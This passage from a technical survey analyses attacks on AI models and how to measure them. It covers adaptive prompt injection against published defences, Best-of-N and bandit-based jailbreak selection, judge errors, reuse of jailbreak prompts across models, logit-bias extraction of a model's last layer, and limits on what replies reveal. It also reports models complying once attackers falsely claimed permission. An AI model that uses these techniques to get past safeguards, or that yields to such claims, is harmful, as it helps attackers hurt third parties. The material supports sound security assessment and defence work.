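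Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models because published attacks had success rates close to zero against them in pilot runs. These low rates do not show how well the models would resist an attack designed for their particular safeguards.

The same caution applies to Luo and Han's results on defences. Their strictest combination used two filters on the prompt, one step that modifies it, and three filters on the answer. It stopped all five representative attacks on GPT-5.4 mini, but also rejected 7.6% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. Luo and Han had picked the attacks because they succeeded against undefended models, so none was adapted to the defences.

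### Attacks adapted to the defence

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Several of these defences guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Success is easier to judge here because a program can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a certain email. In the researchers' search attack, one model wrote new versions of the injected text based on earlier attempts, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search used at most 800 queries. The table compares this attack with a fixed, standard injection text.

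| Target | Defence | Fixed text succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, and PIGuard is a filter that looks for injections. Testing GPT-5 Mini with only the fixed text would have made it seem safe without any defence. PIGuard gave some protection but reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. In the filter tests, the attacker saw both the filter's decision and its confidence score, though a real service might not reveal the score.

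Giving the search a description of the defence also helped. MELON, a defence, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Against a Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence. With a full description, it produced instructions that took effect only in the real run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

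People still did better than the search. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with the search's on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each combination and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

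### Why these rates differ from image results

Unlike an image attack, which is scored by a label and a measured distance, a jailbreak is scored by a judge, and judges make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 missed 7% of the jailbreaks and wrongly counted 16% of the other replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard missed 47% and wrongly counted 7%. At these error rates, if an attack really succeeded on 50 of 100 requests, the count would be about 55 with GPT-4 as the judge and about 30 with Llama Guard.

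Repeated attempts can make false successes more common. If a judge has a 7% chance of wrongly marking a failed reply as a success, and its errors are independent, ten failed replies have a 52% chance of producing at least one false success. The errors probably aren't independent, because judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for a success, but an assessor should still read a sample of the replies counted as successes.

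Which attack ranks higher can depend on the judge. On Llama 3.1, Tan and colleagues found that TAP beat PAIR by 69% to 66% according to the HarmBench classifier. But PAIR scored higher than TAP, 0.709 to 0.645, with a second judge that rates how useful an answer is from 0 to 1.

An attack's reported success rate also depends on which requests researchers choose and how they count attempts. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times and exactly one attempt per request works, the success rate is 10% per attempt but 100% per request. Mehrotra and colleagues reported a 94% success rate for TAP against GPT-4o, while Luo and Han measured 36% with different requests, a different judge and a different budget.

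Tests on open models also usually leave out the safety classifiers that many commercial services add, so the resulting rates measure only one layer of such a service.

### Finding a prompt and using it

Attackers can reuse work from one request on the next, so most of the query counts so far can be misleading because they assume a fresh start each time. Andriushchenko and colleagues used one template for all requests to a given model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo the template alone worked for all 50 requests. On other models, they started the search for harder requests from a suffix found for an easy one, which greatly reduced the number of queries.

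The cost of a reusable prompt therefore has two parts. Suppose an attacker spends 10,000 queries finding one and then uses it for 1,000 requests, with one query each. The total is 11,000 queries, or 11 per request. In general,

queries per success = (search queries + queries spent using the prompt) / number of successes.

If the prompt works for only half of the requests, the attacker needs 22 queries per success, which is still slightly below PAIR's average against GPT-4. Most refusals also come during the search, so an attacker could find the prompt with one account and use it from others.

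The number of queries saved depends on how long the prompt keeps working. If the provider blocks it after 100 successful requests, the average rises to 101 queries per successful request. Well-known prompts do stop working. Luo and Han tested three famous ones that ask the model to play an unrestricted character, and none of them worked on GPT-4o, although the plain request succeeded 7% of the time. They suggest that newer safety training covers these characters.

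An attacker may also find a prompt on one model and use it on another. Of 42 TAP prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked for the same request on GPT-4o, but only 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. When a prompt transfers, the second model's provider sees none of the search. An assessor should record the resources needed for the search and for each use, and how many different requests the finished prompt works for.

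### Whether real attackers search

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's security research group Talos, suggests that many attackers don't need to search. The analysts studied prompt logs and other files that attackers left behind while using AI tools for hacking, fraud and spam. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Others said they owned the equipment, described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws), or split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

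Some attackers did something close to PAIR by hand. One was building tools to flood websites with traffic. The model wrote the basic tools before it began to object, and he then kept rewording his requests. Another gave up arguing and switched to a model without safety training. A third created a reusable prompt without automated search by storing the claim of permission in the assistant's permanent memory, so that it applied to every later session.

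The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so skilled attackers are probably under-represented. They also mostly concern computer security, where claims of permission are often true, so a model has some reason to accept them. Such claims may work less well for requests with fewer legitimate uses. The logs are still a reason to test plain requests and false claims of permission before spending money on a search, as are the phishing pages that got past a detector after simple cropping and blurring.

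## Combining attempts and choosing among them

An attacker whose first attempt fails can repeat it, try a different attack or move on to an easier target. These choices can turn a low success rate per attempt into a high one overall, so an assessor needs to know how success rates combine across attempts.

### Repeating an attempt

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

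1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a probability p of 2% of succeeding, the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If instead half the targets have a p of 4% and the other half have a p of zero, the average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts on each target the attacker has beaten 98% of the vulnerable half and none of the others, which is 49% overall. For a given average p, any variation between targets lowers the overall success rate, because the attacker gains nothing from further attempts on a target they have already beaten.

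The same spread in difficulty makes success curves flatten. Attacks succeed on the easy targets first, so the remaining targets are harder on average and each extra attempt adds less. In the split example, the curve reaches 43% after 50 attempts, gains six points from the next 50, and never passes 50%. A test with one attempt per target would give a success rate of about 2% whether the targets were all alike or split in half, so an assessor has to make several attempts on each target to tell the difference.

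Attempts on the same target can also fail together. If a model runs at temperature zero and the prompt stays the same, the hundredth reply will be much like the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts differ only if there is some randomness in how the attacker writes the prompt, or in the target or its defence. For an assessor who has stored M replies to one request, s of them successes, it gives the chance that a random N of those replies include a success:

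1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five successes among 100 stored replies, ten replies have a 42% chance of including one. The formula is exact for the stored replies. It describes a real attacker only if the attacker's attempts vary as much as the stored ones did.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested plain repetition on Llama 2 with 50 harmful requests in their original wording. None succeeded with one reply per request, but with 100 replies each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models locally, half got at least one reply that a strict judge counted as a success.

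Comparisons between attacks can also mislead when one attack gets more attempts than another. On Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and DeepInception, a fixed science-fiction template, succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 replies per request, and the template only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five replies, the template succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting attack on 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

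### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated attempts. The attack takes a harmful request, scrambles some letters, changes capitals at random, alters a few characters, and sends the result. It repeats this with new random changes until a reply counts as harmful or N attempts have failed. No attempt depends on an earlier one, so the attacker can send them all at once.

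The researchers used 159 requests, made up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked every apparent success by hand. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude answered only 0.6% when asked each one once, in plain form. With up to 100 attempts per request, the success rate for Claude was 41%. These models are two years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

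Over 500 attempts, success rates on three leading models were 3.5 to 22 times as high with the random changes as with repetition alone. Yet Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which changes worked for which request. When they resent each successful text prompt 100 times, only about 30% of the replies were harmful. Most of these prompts are therefore poor candidates for reuse, unlike the templates and suffixes in the previous section, and an attacker who wants answers to 50 requests has to repeat most of the work 50 times.

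Some requests were consistently harder than others. When the researchers ranked requests by the number of attempts they took, the rankings for different models mostly had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So the targets in a real test are closer to the split example than to a set of equally difficult targets.

### Predicting success over many attempts

Ten thousand attempts per request are expensive to run and judge, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

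−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

to their first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the rate at the full number, 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to attack.

Differences in difficulty between targets can produce a curve of this shape. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies across problems according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts then falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α). The exponent α is small if many problems have a chance of success close to zero.

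Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast for jailbreaks. They make n attempts on each request, estimate α from the number of successes per request, and compute

share failing after N attempts = share failing after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 40% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%, and for 10,000 it is 10%. In tests of this method, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. An attack's rank can also change with the number of attempts allowed. In the same tests, random changes to the text did worse against GPT-4.1 mini than a trained attacker model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by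 the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. In up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, so failures disappeared faster and faster. His own statistical model has five parameters and lets the exponent change. Fitted to 100 variations of each request, it predicted the share still failing at up to 10,000 more accurately than Feng and colleagues' method. The evidence comes from small open AI models. In most of the experiments he added noise inside the AI model, which an outside attacker can't do, but the same structure held when he changed characters instead.

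Every forecast of this kind needs an assumption about the hardest targets. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n attempts per target do not, in general, determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many targets the assessor tests. In the example above, 40% of requests had survived 100 attempts. The share surviving 1,000 attempts would be 0.4^10, or about 0.01%, if all requests were equally hard, and still 40% if the survivors were impossible to break. The forecast of 20% lies between these extremes because of how the Beta distribution models the hardest requests.

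The number of successes on each target narrows the range of possible failure rates, sometimes greatly. Singh and Singh tested this on maths and programming problems, using 10,000 attempts per problem that other researchers had published. From 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and problem set. From 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% for two models on one set of maths problems, and to almost nothing on another set. It is therefore worth using extra attempts on the targets where none has succeeded yet, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does.

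### Running different attacks on the same target

An attacker can also run several attacks and count a target as beaten if any of them works. How much this helps depends on how much the successes overlap. Suppose one attack beats 40% of targets and another beats 30%. If the second beats only targets that the first also beats, the combined success rate is still 40%. If their successes are independent, it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%, and if they never overlap, it is 70%. Adding a weak attack that works in an unusual way can therefore raise the combined rate more than adding a strong one that resembles those the attacker already has.

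AutoAttack, a standard test suite for image classifiers that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines three white-box attacks with Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack doesn't use the gradient, so it can still work when a defence masks the gradient and the other three may fail. The three white-box attacks need the model's weights, so a provider can run the full suite on its own model, but an outside attacker can't run it against a service.

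Different people also succeed against different defences. In Nasr and colleagues' prompt injection contest, the participants together beat every defence they faced, although no single participant beat them all.

An attacker can also combine attacks within a single attempt. Hughes and colleagues began each prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of invented exchanges in which a model complies with harmful requests. This alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. When they also made random changes to both the exchanges and the request, the success rate reached 74% after 274 attempts. Random changes alone had needed about 6,000 attempts to reach that rate. The combination needed fewer because the exchanges made each attempt more likely to succeed.

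### Starting from transferred examples

Transfer attacks and query-based attacks combine well because a transferred image often fails but takes only one query to test, while a query-based search usually works but takes many. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) created an adversarial example using several surrogate models and sent it to the target. If it failed, they started a score-based search from it, still measuring the perturbation bound from the original image.

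The table shows their results with AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients from random directions. The figures include the images on which the transferred example worked at once. The "hardened" model was trained on adversarial examples, and the attacks on it were untargeted. All the other attacks were targeted.

| Target | Transferred examples that worked at once | Queries per success, from the original image | Queries per success, from the transferred example |
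|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 |

Transferred examples that failed to fool the target were still useful as starting points for a query search. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, searches that began at a failed example took 781 queries per image, compared with 2,143 for searches that began at the original image. On ImageNet, nearly all of the saving came from better starting points, because direct transfer succeeded on only 3–4% of images.

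Surrogates save more queries when their training resembles the target's. Against the hardened model, surrogates with ordinary training saved less than 4% of the queries. Hardened surrogates saved about 20%, and four times as many of their examples transferred. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can send some examples from each kind of surrogate and continue with whichever kind does better.

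Attackers can also retrain the surrogates on the replies they already have from the target, but the results are mixed. For handwritten digits, retraining cut the number of queries per success from 282 to 194. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it raised the number from 276 to 459, and far fewer examples transferred. Suya and colleagues suspect that the images from a search are too similar to train a good surrogate, since each search produces hundreds of slight variations on one picture.

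They also looked at whether a surrogate's gradient could guide the search, but gave up the idea because the surrogate's gradient was almost perpendicular to the target's. Other researchers have since used surrogate gradients successfully as rough first guesses, as in the label-only attack with transfer-based priors described earlier.

### Attacking the easiest targets first

An attacker who needs to succeed on only some targets, like the spammer described earlier who can use any of a hundred banned pictures, can avoid most of the queries by finding the easy ones.

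Suya and colleagues ranked images in two stages. Before querying the target, they ranked the images by how many surrogates their adversarial examples fooled, breaking ties in favor of examples that had taken fewer white-box steps to create. They then sent the target one transferred example per image in that order. If they needed more successes, they ranked the images that had failed by the scores the target returned, starting with those closest to a wrong class.

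On the hardened CIFAR-10 model, the attack with ranking needed 20.4 queries on average to get its first ten successes out of 1,000 images. An attacker who works through the images in random order, and searches on each until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit of 4,000 queries, needs 24,054. Most of this difference comes from trying every image once before spending more queries on any of them. Sending one transferred example per image in random order produced ten successes in about 101 queries, which is fewer by a factor of about 240. Ranking the images reduced the number by a further factor of five.

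The target's scores became important once no direct transfers were left. The next ten successes took 1,248 queries when the researchers ranked the remaining images by those scores, 3,465 when they ranked them using only information from the surrogates, and 26,336 in random order. If a service returns only labels, an attacker can't rank images by the target's scores but can still rank them using surrogates.

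On ImageNet, where few examples transferred, one success out of 100 images took 28 queries instead of about 15,000. Ten successes took about 79,000 instead of 286,000, a proportionally much smaller reduction. The average number of queries per success can therefore greatly overstate how many the first few successes need.

Text attackers could probably do something similar. The same requests tend to be hard on different models, so an attacker could try all of them on an open model first and send the target only those for which the attack succeeded quickly.

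### Learning which jailbreak to use

Dozens of jailbreaks are public, and their success varies greatly between models. With 70 jailbreaks and 1,000 requests, trying every combination takes 70,000 queries. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) instead treat the choice of jailbreak as a bandit problem, an approach also used by the gradient attack described earlier. The attacker tries one jailbreak per request and uses the result to choose the jailbreak for the next request, which reduces the total to 1,000 queries.

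One of the methods they tested is EXP3, which keeps a weight for each of n jailbreaks, all equal at the start. In each round it does the following:

1. Give each jailbreak the probability p = (1 − γ) × (its weight / sum of all weights) + γ/n. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the choice stays purely random.
2. Draw a jailbreak with these probabilities and use it on the next request.
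3. If it worked, multiply its weight by e^(γ/(n × p)). If it failed, leave the weight alone.

With 70 jailbreaks and γ = 0.14, each jailbreak starts with a probability of 1/70, so a success multiplies its weight by e^0.14, an increase of 15%. A success adds only 0.4% to the weight of a jailbreak that EXP3 already picks half the time, but it multiplies the weight by 2.7 for a jailbreak at the lowest possible probability, 0.14/70. Dividing by p compensates for the few chances a rarely chosen jailbreak has to succeed.

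The formula for γ that Shukla and colleagues print is probably a misprint, so the value is worth checking before repeating the experiment. The printed formula gives γ = 1 for 70 jailbreaks, which would make EXP3 choose at random forever, but their results show it settling on particular jailbreaks. The usual formula also divides by the number of rounds inside the square root, which gives about 0.14 for their experiment.

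Another method, Thompson sampling, counts each jailbreak's successes and failures. In each round, it uses these counts to draw a plausible success rate for every jailbreak, then tries the one with the highest draw. The draws vary widely for a jailbreak with few attempts, so the method keeps trying it until there are enough results to judge it.

The researchers let these methods learn on 9,036 harmful requests and then tested them on 1,239 others, with 15 open-weight models as targets. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 44% of the test requests on average. The best single jailbreak raised this to 73%. When the learning and test requests covered different subjects, EXP3 averaged 73% and Thompson sampling 85%. The gain was largest on models with unusual weaknesses. Against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the jailbreak that did best on average succeeded 6% of the time, compared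 with 49% for Thompson sampling.

The study's main result, an average success rate of 97%, comes from trying five different jailbreaks on each test request and counting a success if any of them works. The figure therefore reflects both learning and the kind of pooling that AutoAttack uses, and it requires five queries per request.

An attacker can do much of the learning on a model other than the target. When EXP3 learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and then attacked the 27-billion-parameter one, it succeeded 87% of the time, two percentage points less than when it learned on the larger model itself. Choices learned on a small Llama model succeeded on only 21% of requests to Grok, a commercial service, in a small trial that was the study's only test on a closed model.

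### What the theory guarantees

Bandit methods have mathematical guarantees about regret. Average regret is the success rate of the single best jailbreak, chosen with hindsight, minus the method's success rate. If the best jailbreak would have worked on 80% of the requests and the attacker succeeded on 65%, the average regret is 0.15.

For EXP3 with n options and T rounds, the standard worst-case bound on average regret is

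2.62 × √(n × ln n / T).

With 70 jailbreaks and 9,036 rounds, the regret bound is 0.48. If the best jailbreak succeeds 73% of the time, this guarantees the attacker a success rate of only 25%, which is lower than the rate without any jailbreak. For 1,000 rounds the bound is 1.43. Since regret can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing for the comparison between 1,000 queries and 70,000.

The good results must have another explanation, most likely that the problem was far easier than the worst case. Sixteen of the 70 jailbreaks succeeded more than about 60% of the time on average, so an attacker could do well without finding the best one. The worst case also allows payoffs to change over time in ways that mislead the learner, but these models stayed fixed. A provider that blocks popular jailbreaks during the attack would make the problem harder and closer to the worst case.

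An attacker could use the same budget more simply, by spending the 9,036 queries testing each jailbreak on 129 requests and then using the most successful one. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could mislead this attacker. For one Llama model, they built an order in which a poor jailbreak scored best in the test and then succeeded on 5.1% of the real requests, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. But the attacker can guard against this by shuffling the requests. A success rate measured on 129 random requests has a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a good jailbreak from a bad one.

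Bandit methods have a clearer advantage when queries are scarce. With 1,000 queries, an equal split gives each jailbreak only 14 requests, so its estimated success rate has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. A bandit method soon stops trying jailbreaks that keep failing. An attacker can therefore find the few that work without testing them all thoroughly, so an assessor can take little reassurance if most jailbreaks on a long public list fail on the system.

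### Knowing which attempt worked

Every method in this section needs a judge, human or automated, to recognise a success. Repetition makes this harder because, as the previous section showed, a judge's false successes accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed replies is about 63%.

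A judge's false positives matter more when real successes are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 really succeeds, and the judge accepts every real success but also about 1% of failures. Among 1,000 replies it will accept about 11, ten of them false. An attack that stops at the first accepted reply will therefore usually stop too early. Hughes and colleagues found that the success curve seemed to level off for two of their models because the automatic judge had ended some searches on replies that people later rejected.

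Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 replies to each plain request and found that the success rate depended almost entirely on the judge. A check for refusal phrases found at least one success for 100% of the requests, partly because it accepted incoherent text. A trained classifier found one for 80%, the strict judge for 50%, and one researcher's informal reading for about 42%.

Biroli had people check 500 replies without seeing the automatic judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the replies that Granite Guardian had marked as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% for replies that both had marked. Requiring Granite Guardian to mark a reply as well therefore removed fewer than half of the HarmBench classifier's false successes. It would have removed far more if the two judges' errors had been independent.

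A bandit can also learn to favor attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96% when measured by the check for refusals and 2.7% when measured by the strict judge. On Vicuna, most of the replies they reviewed were just translations of the request back into English. A bandit that relied on the check for refusals would settle on this attack, and its measured success rate would be misleadingly high. The judge that Shukla and colleagues used was right on about 94% of its validation examples. If it wrongly accepts 5% of failed replies, five failed attempts on one request will produce at least one false success 23% of the time, so the figure of 97% is probably somewhat too high.

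Some attackers don't need a judge because they can check the result themselves. A person trying to get a banned picture onto a site can see whether it appears, and someone who asked for a program can run it. The success rate over k attempts is the right measure of exposure to these attackers, since one success is enough however many other attempts fail.

Other attackers can't tell which replies are correct. Someone who asks for a dangerous procedure without the knowledge to assess it may end up with 100 replies, only a few of them correct. If testing a reply costs money or is dangerous, the number of tests becomes the limit. If only one of 11 accepted replies is correct, an attacker who can test five has a 45% chance of including it.

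An attacker may also get only one attempt at the real target, for example with an email that an AI agent will read once. An attack that works 2% of the time then has only that 2% chance, rather than the 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Such an attacker gains most from practising on a surrogate or their own copy of the product, then sending the version that worked most reliably. An assessor should therefore report two rates: the success rate of a single attempt, made with the attack that did best in practice runs, and the rate of at least one success in k attempts. They should also state which rate fits the attacker they have in mind.

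## Limiting what each reply reveals

Most of the attacks described so far rely on information in the model's replies, and the provider decides what those replies contain. It can return fewer scores, round them, return only a decision, delay or merge decisions, add randomness, or reshape the scores to mislead an attacker. Honest customers get the same replies, so each of these changes also makes the service less useful to them.

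### Fewer, coarser or later replies

Returning only the top few scores has little effect on most customers, because few of them use the lower-ranked scores. It is a problem for customers who care about one rare class. For example, a wildlife park that wants to know how likely a photograph is to show a snow leopard gets no score if that class falls outside the top five. As explained earlier, this limit mainly hinders targeted attacks.

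Rounding scores to two decimals affects customers even less, since few people act on the difference between 0.931 and 0.934. Attackers can respond by taking larger steps, as Square Attack does. They can also query near a point where the rounded score changes, and a two-decimal score has about a hundred such points, compared with one for a label. If an image scores almost exactly 0.925, a tiny change flips the reply between 0.92 and 0.93, and the attacker can estimate the gradient from these flips just as HopSkipJump does at the boundary between classes.

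Language model interfaces usually report logarithms of probabilities, and rounding these hides much less than rounding the probabilities themselves. Suppose a change to a prompt raises the probability that the answer begins with "Sure" from 0.1% to 0.2%. To two decimals, both probabilities round to 0.00, but their natural logarithms round to −6.91 and −6.21, so the attacker still sees the improvement.

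Returning only a decision hides the score, which some customers need. A hospital may want a specialist to look at every scan with more than a 5% chance of showing a tumour, and a moderation team may want to check pictures that score between 0.4 and 0.6. The provider could let each customer set a threshold and return only "above" or "below". But an attacker who can keep changing the threshold can find the score to within a hundredth by bisection in seven queries. To prevent this, the provider would have to fix each customer's threshold for long periods.

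Delaying replies slows attacks that choose each query after seeing the last reply. If the site returns verdicts once a day, a ten-step bisection between two pictures takes ten days. But the attacker can reach the same precision in one day by sending 1,023 evenly spaced blends of the two pictures at once. A delay therefore works best together with a limit on the number of queries. Honest users also have to wait. If the site posts pictures first and checks them later, banned ones stay visible in the meantime.

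A provider can also merge several decisions into one reply, for instance by reporting only that at least one of ten uploaded pictures broke the rules. An honest user then doesn't know which picture to remove, while an attacker can fill the other nine places with harmless pictures and learn as much as before. For a language model, the provider can likewise send the same message whether the model refused a request or a separate classifier blocked it. This keeps attackers from learning which layer to work on, but it also makes it harder for honest developers to know what to fix.

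### The token probabilities that OpenAI restricted in 2024

Another feature of the same interface can defeat a limit on scores. Until March 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it also offered a setting called logit bias. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Logit bias let customers add a number to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for example to stop the model from using certain words.

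*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use reported log-probabilities and adjustable token biases together to recover the full list of scores, called logits. Suppose the interface returns the top five tokens with their log-probabilities. The attacker adds the same large bias to four chosen tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside the token that would normally come first. Each reported log-probability equals the token's logit, plus any bias, minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the unbiased token's value from a biased token's value removes the shared term, and subtracting the bias leaves the difference between their original logits. Each query therefore reveals four more logits relative to the top one, so 25,000 queries reveal the whole list for one prompt if the model has 100,000 tokens.

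The researchers used such lists to extract part of the model. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce one logit per token, and h is much smaller than the number of tokens. Once the attacker has h complete lists of logits from different prompts, every further list is normally a weighted sum of the earlier ones, so the attacker can find h by counting the lists that aren't. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count rose with the number of prompts and stopped at 2,048, the model's true h. The attacker can then use more linear algebra to recover the matrix itself, up to an ambiguity that queries can't fully resolve.

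With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the hidden dimension, h, for under 200 dollars, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. One layer is far from a working copy of a model, but someone searching for a jailbreak could also use the same trick to track the probability of "Sure" even while that word was far outside the top five.

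The researchers told the affected companies in December 2023. Their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates OpenAI's change to 3 March 2024, shortly after Google's. Both companies limited requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Providers that had never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable. The change also affected some honest developers, who had used the combination to read the probabilities of one-word answers they chose. Afterwards, the interface returned the probabilities from before the bias was applied.

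### Counting the bits in a reply

A provider choosing among these limits would like to know how many more queries each one forces an attacker to make. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose measuring this with mutual information, which is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. If the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, a reply that is always right gives one bit, and a reply that is right 60% of the time gives about 0.03 bits.

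Their attacker wants to infer some unknown property of the model or its answers. They state that the number of queries has to be at least

log₂(1/error) / leakage,

where the error is the attacker's accepted chance of failure and the leakage is the number of bits per reply. For an error of 1%, log₂(1/error) is about 6.64. If each reply leaks 0.1 bit, the formula gives about 66 queries, and if it leaks 0.01 bit, about 664. Halving the leakage doubles the number of queries, while reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% also only doubles it.

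The proof does not support this formula for a yes-or-no property. It relies on Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information that the guesser has. If both answers are equally likely at first, the inequality requires that

total leakage ≥ 1 − H(error),

where H(error) is the uncertainty that remains when the guess is wrong with that probability. For an error of 1%, H is about 0.08, so the attacker needs 0.92 bits in total. That means about 9 queries at 0.1 bit each, or 92 at 0.01 bit, instead of 66 and 664. Kaneko and Baldwin note that H(error) is smaller than log₂(1/error) and conclude that the total leakage has to be at least log₂(1/error). But the inequality subtracts H(error), so an upper limit on it can't produce that conclusion. The conclusion is also impossible to satisfy here, because it asks for 6.64 bits about a property that contains only one.

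The formula fails when a reply states the answer outright. Such a reply leaks one bit, and the attacker needs only one query, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6. It also fails when replies are only hints. If each reply independently points to the right answer 60% of the time, the formula gives a minimum of 229 queries. An attacker who counts the replies and stops when one answer leads by 12 needs about 59 on average and is wrong less than 1% of the time. The number of queries does grow in proportion to log(1/error) here, but the formula's minimum is about four times too high.

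For a long secret, such as a hidden system prompt, the formula can give a minimum number of queries that is valid but far too low. If the prompt is equally likely to be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, Fano's inequality requires 989 bits for an error of 1%. At 0.1 bit per reply, that takes 9,890 queries, while the formula gives 66. *Spore* (2026), which uses the formula unchanged to compare attacks that extract private data, notes that a yes-or-no target limits leakage to one bit per query, but one bit is also the limit for all the queries together.

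Inferring a hidden property is also different from finding a prompt that works. For jailbreaks, Kaneko and Baldwin define the unknown property as whether the reply is harmful, which the attacker can usually see by reading it. Similarly, a thief trying codes on a lock with 10,000 possible codes learns with certainty whether each one works, but needs about 5,000 attempts on average to find the right one. Conversely, an attack succeeds on the first query if the model complies with the plain request, however little its replies reveal. A provider therefore shouldn't use the formula to decide how many queries are safe to allow.

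Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several open models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. They needed roughly a thousand queries when the model returned only the text of its answer, about a hundred when it also returned token probabilities, and a few dozen when it returned its full written reasoning.

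The researchers then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. Across the seven models, the slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 for attacks that adapted to the replies, and from −0.32 to 0.26 for an attack that only paraphrased the request. More detailed replies help only an attacker who uses them, so a test with fixed prompts can't show how well a limit on feedback works.

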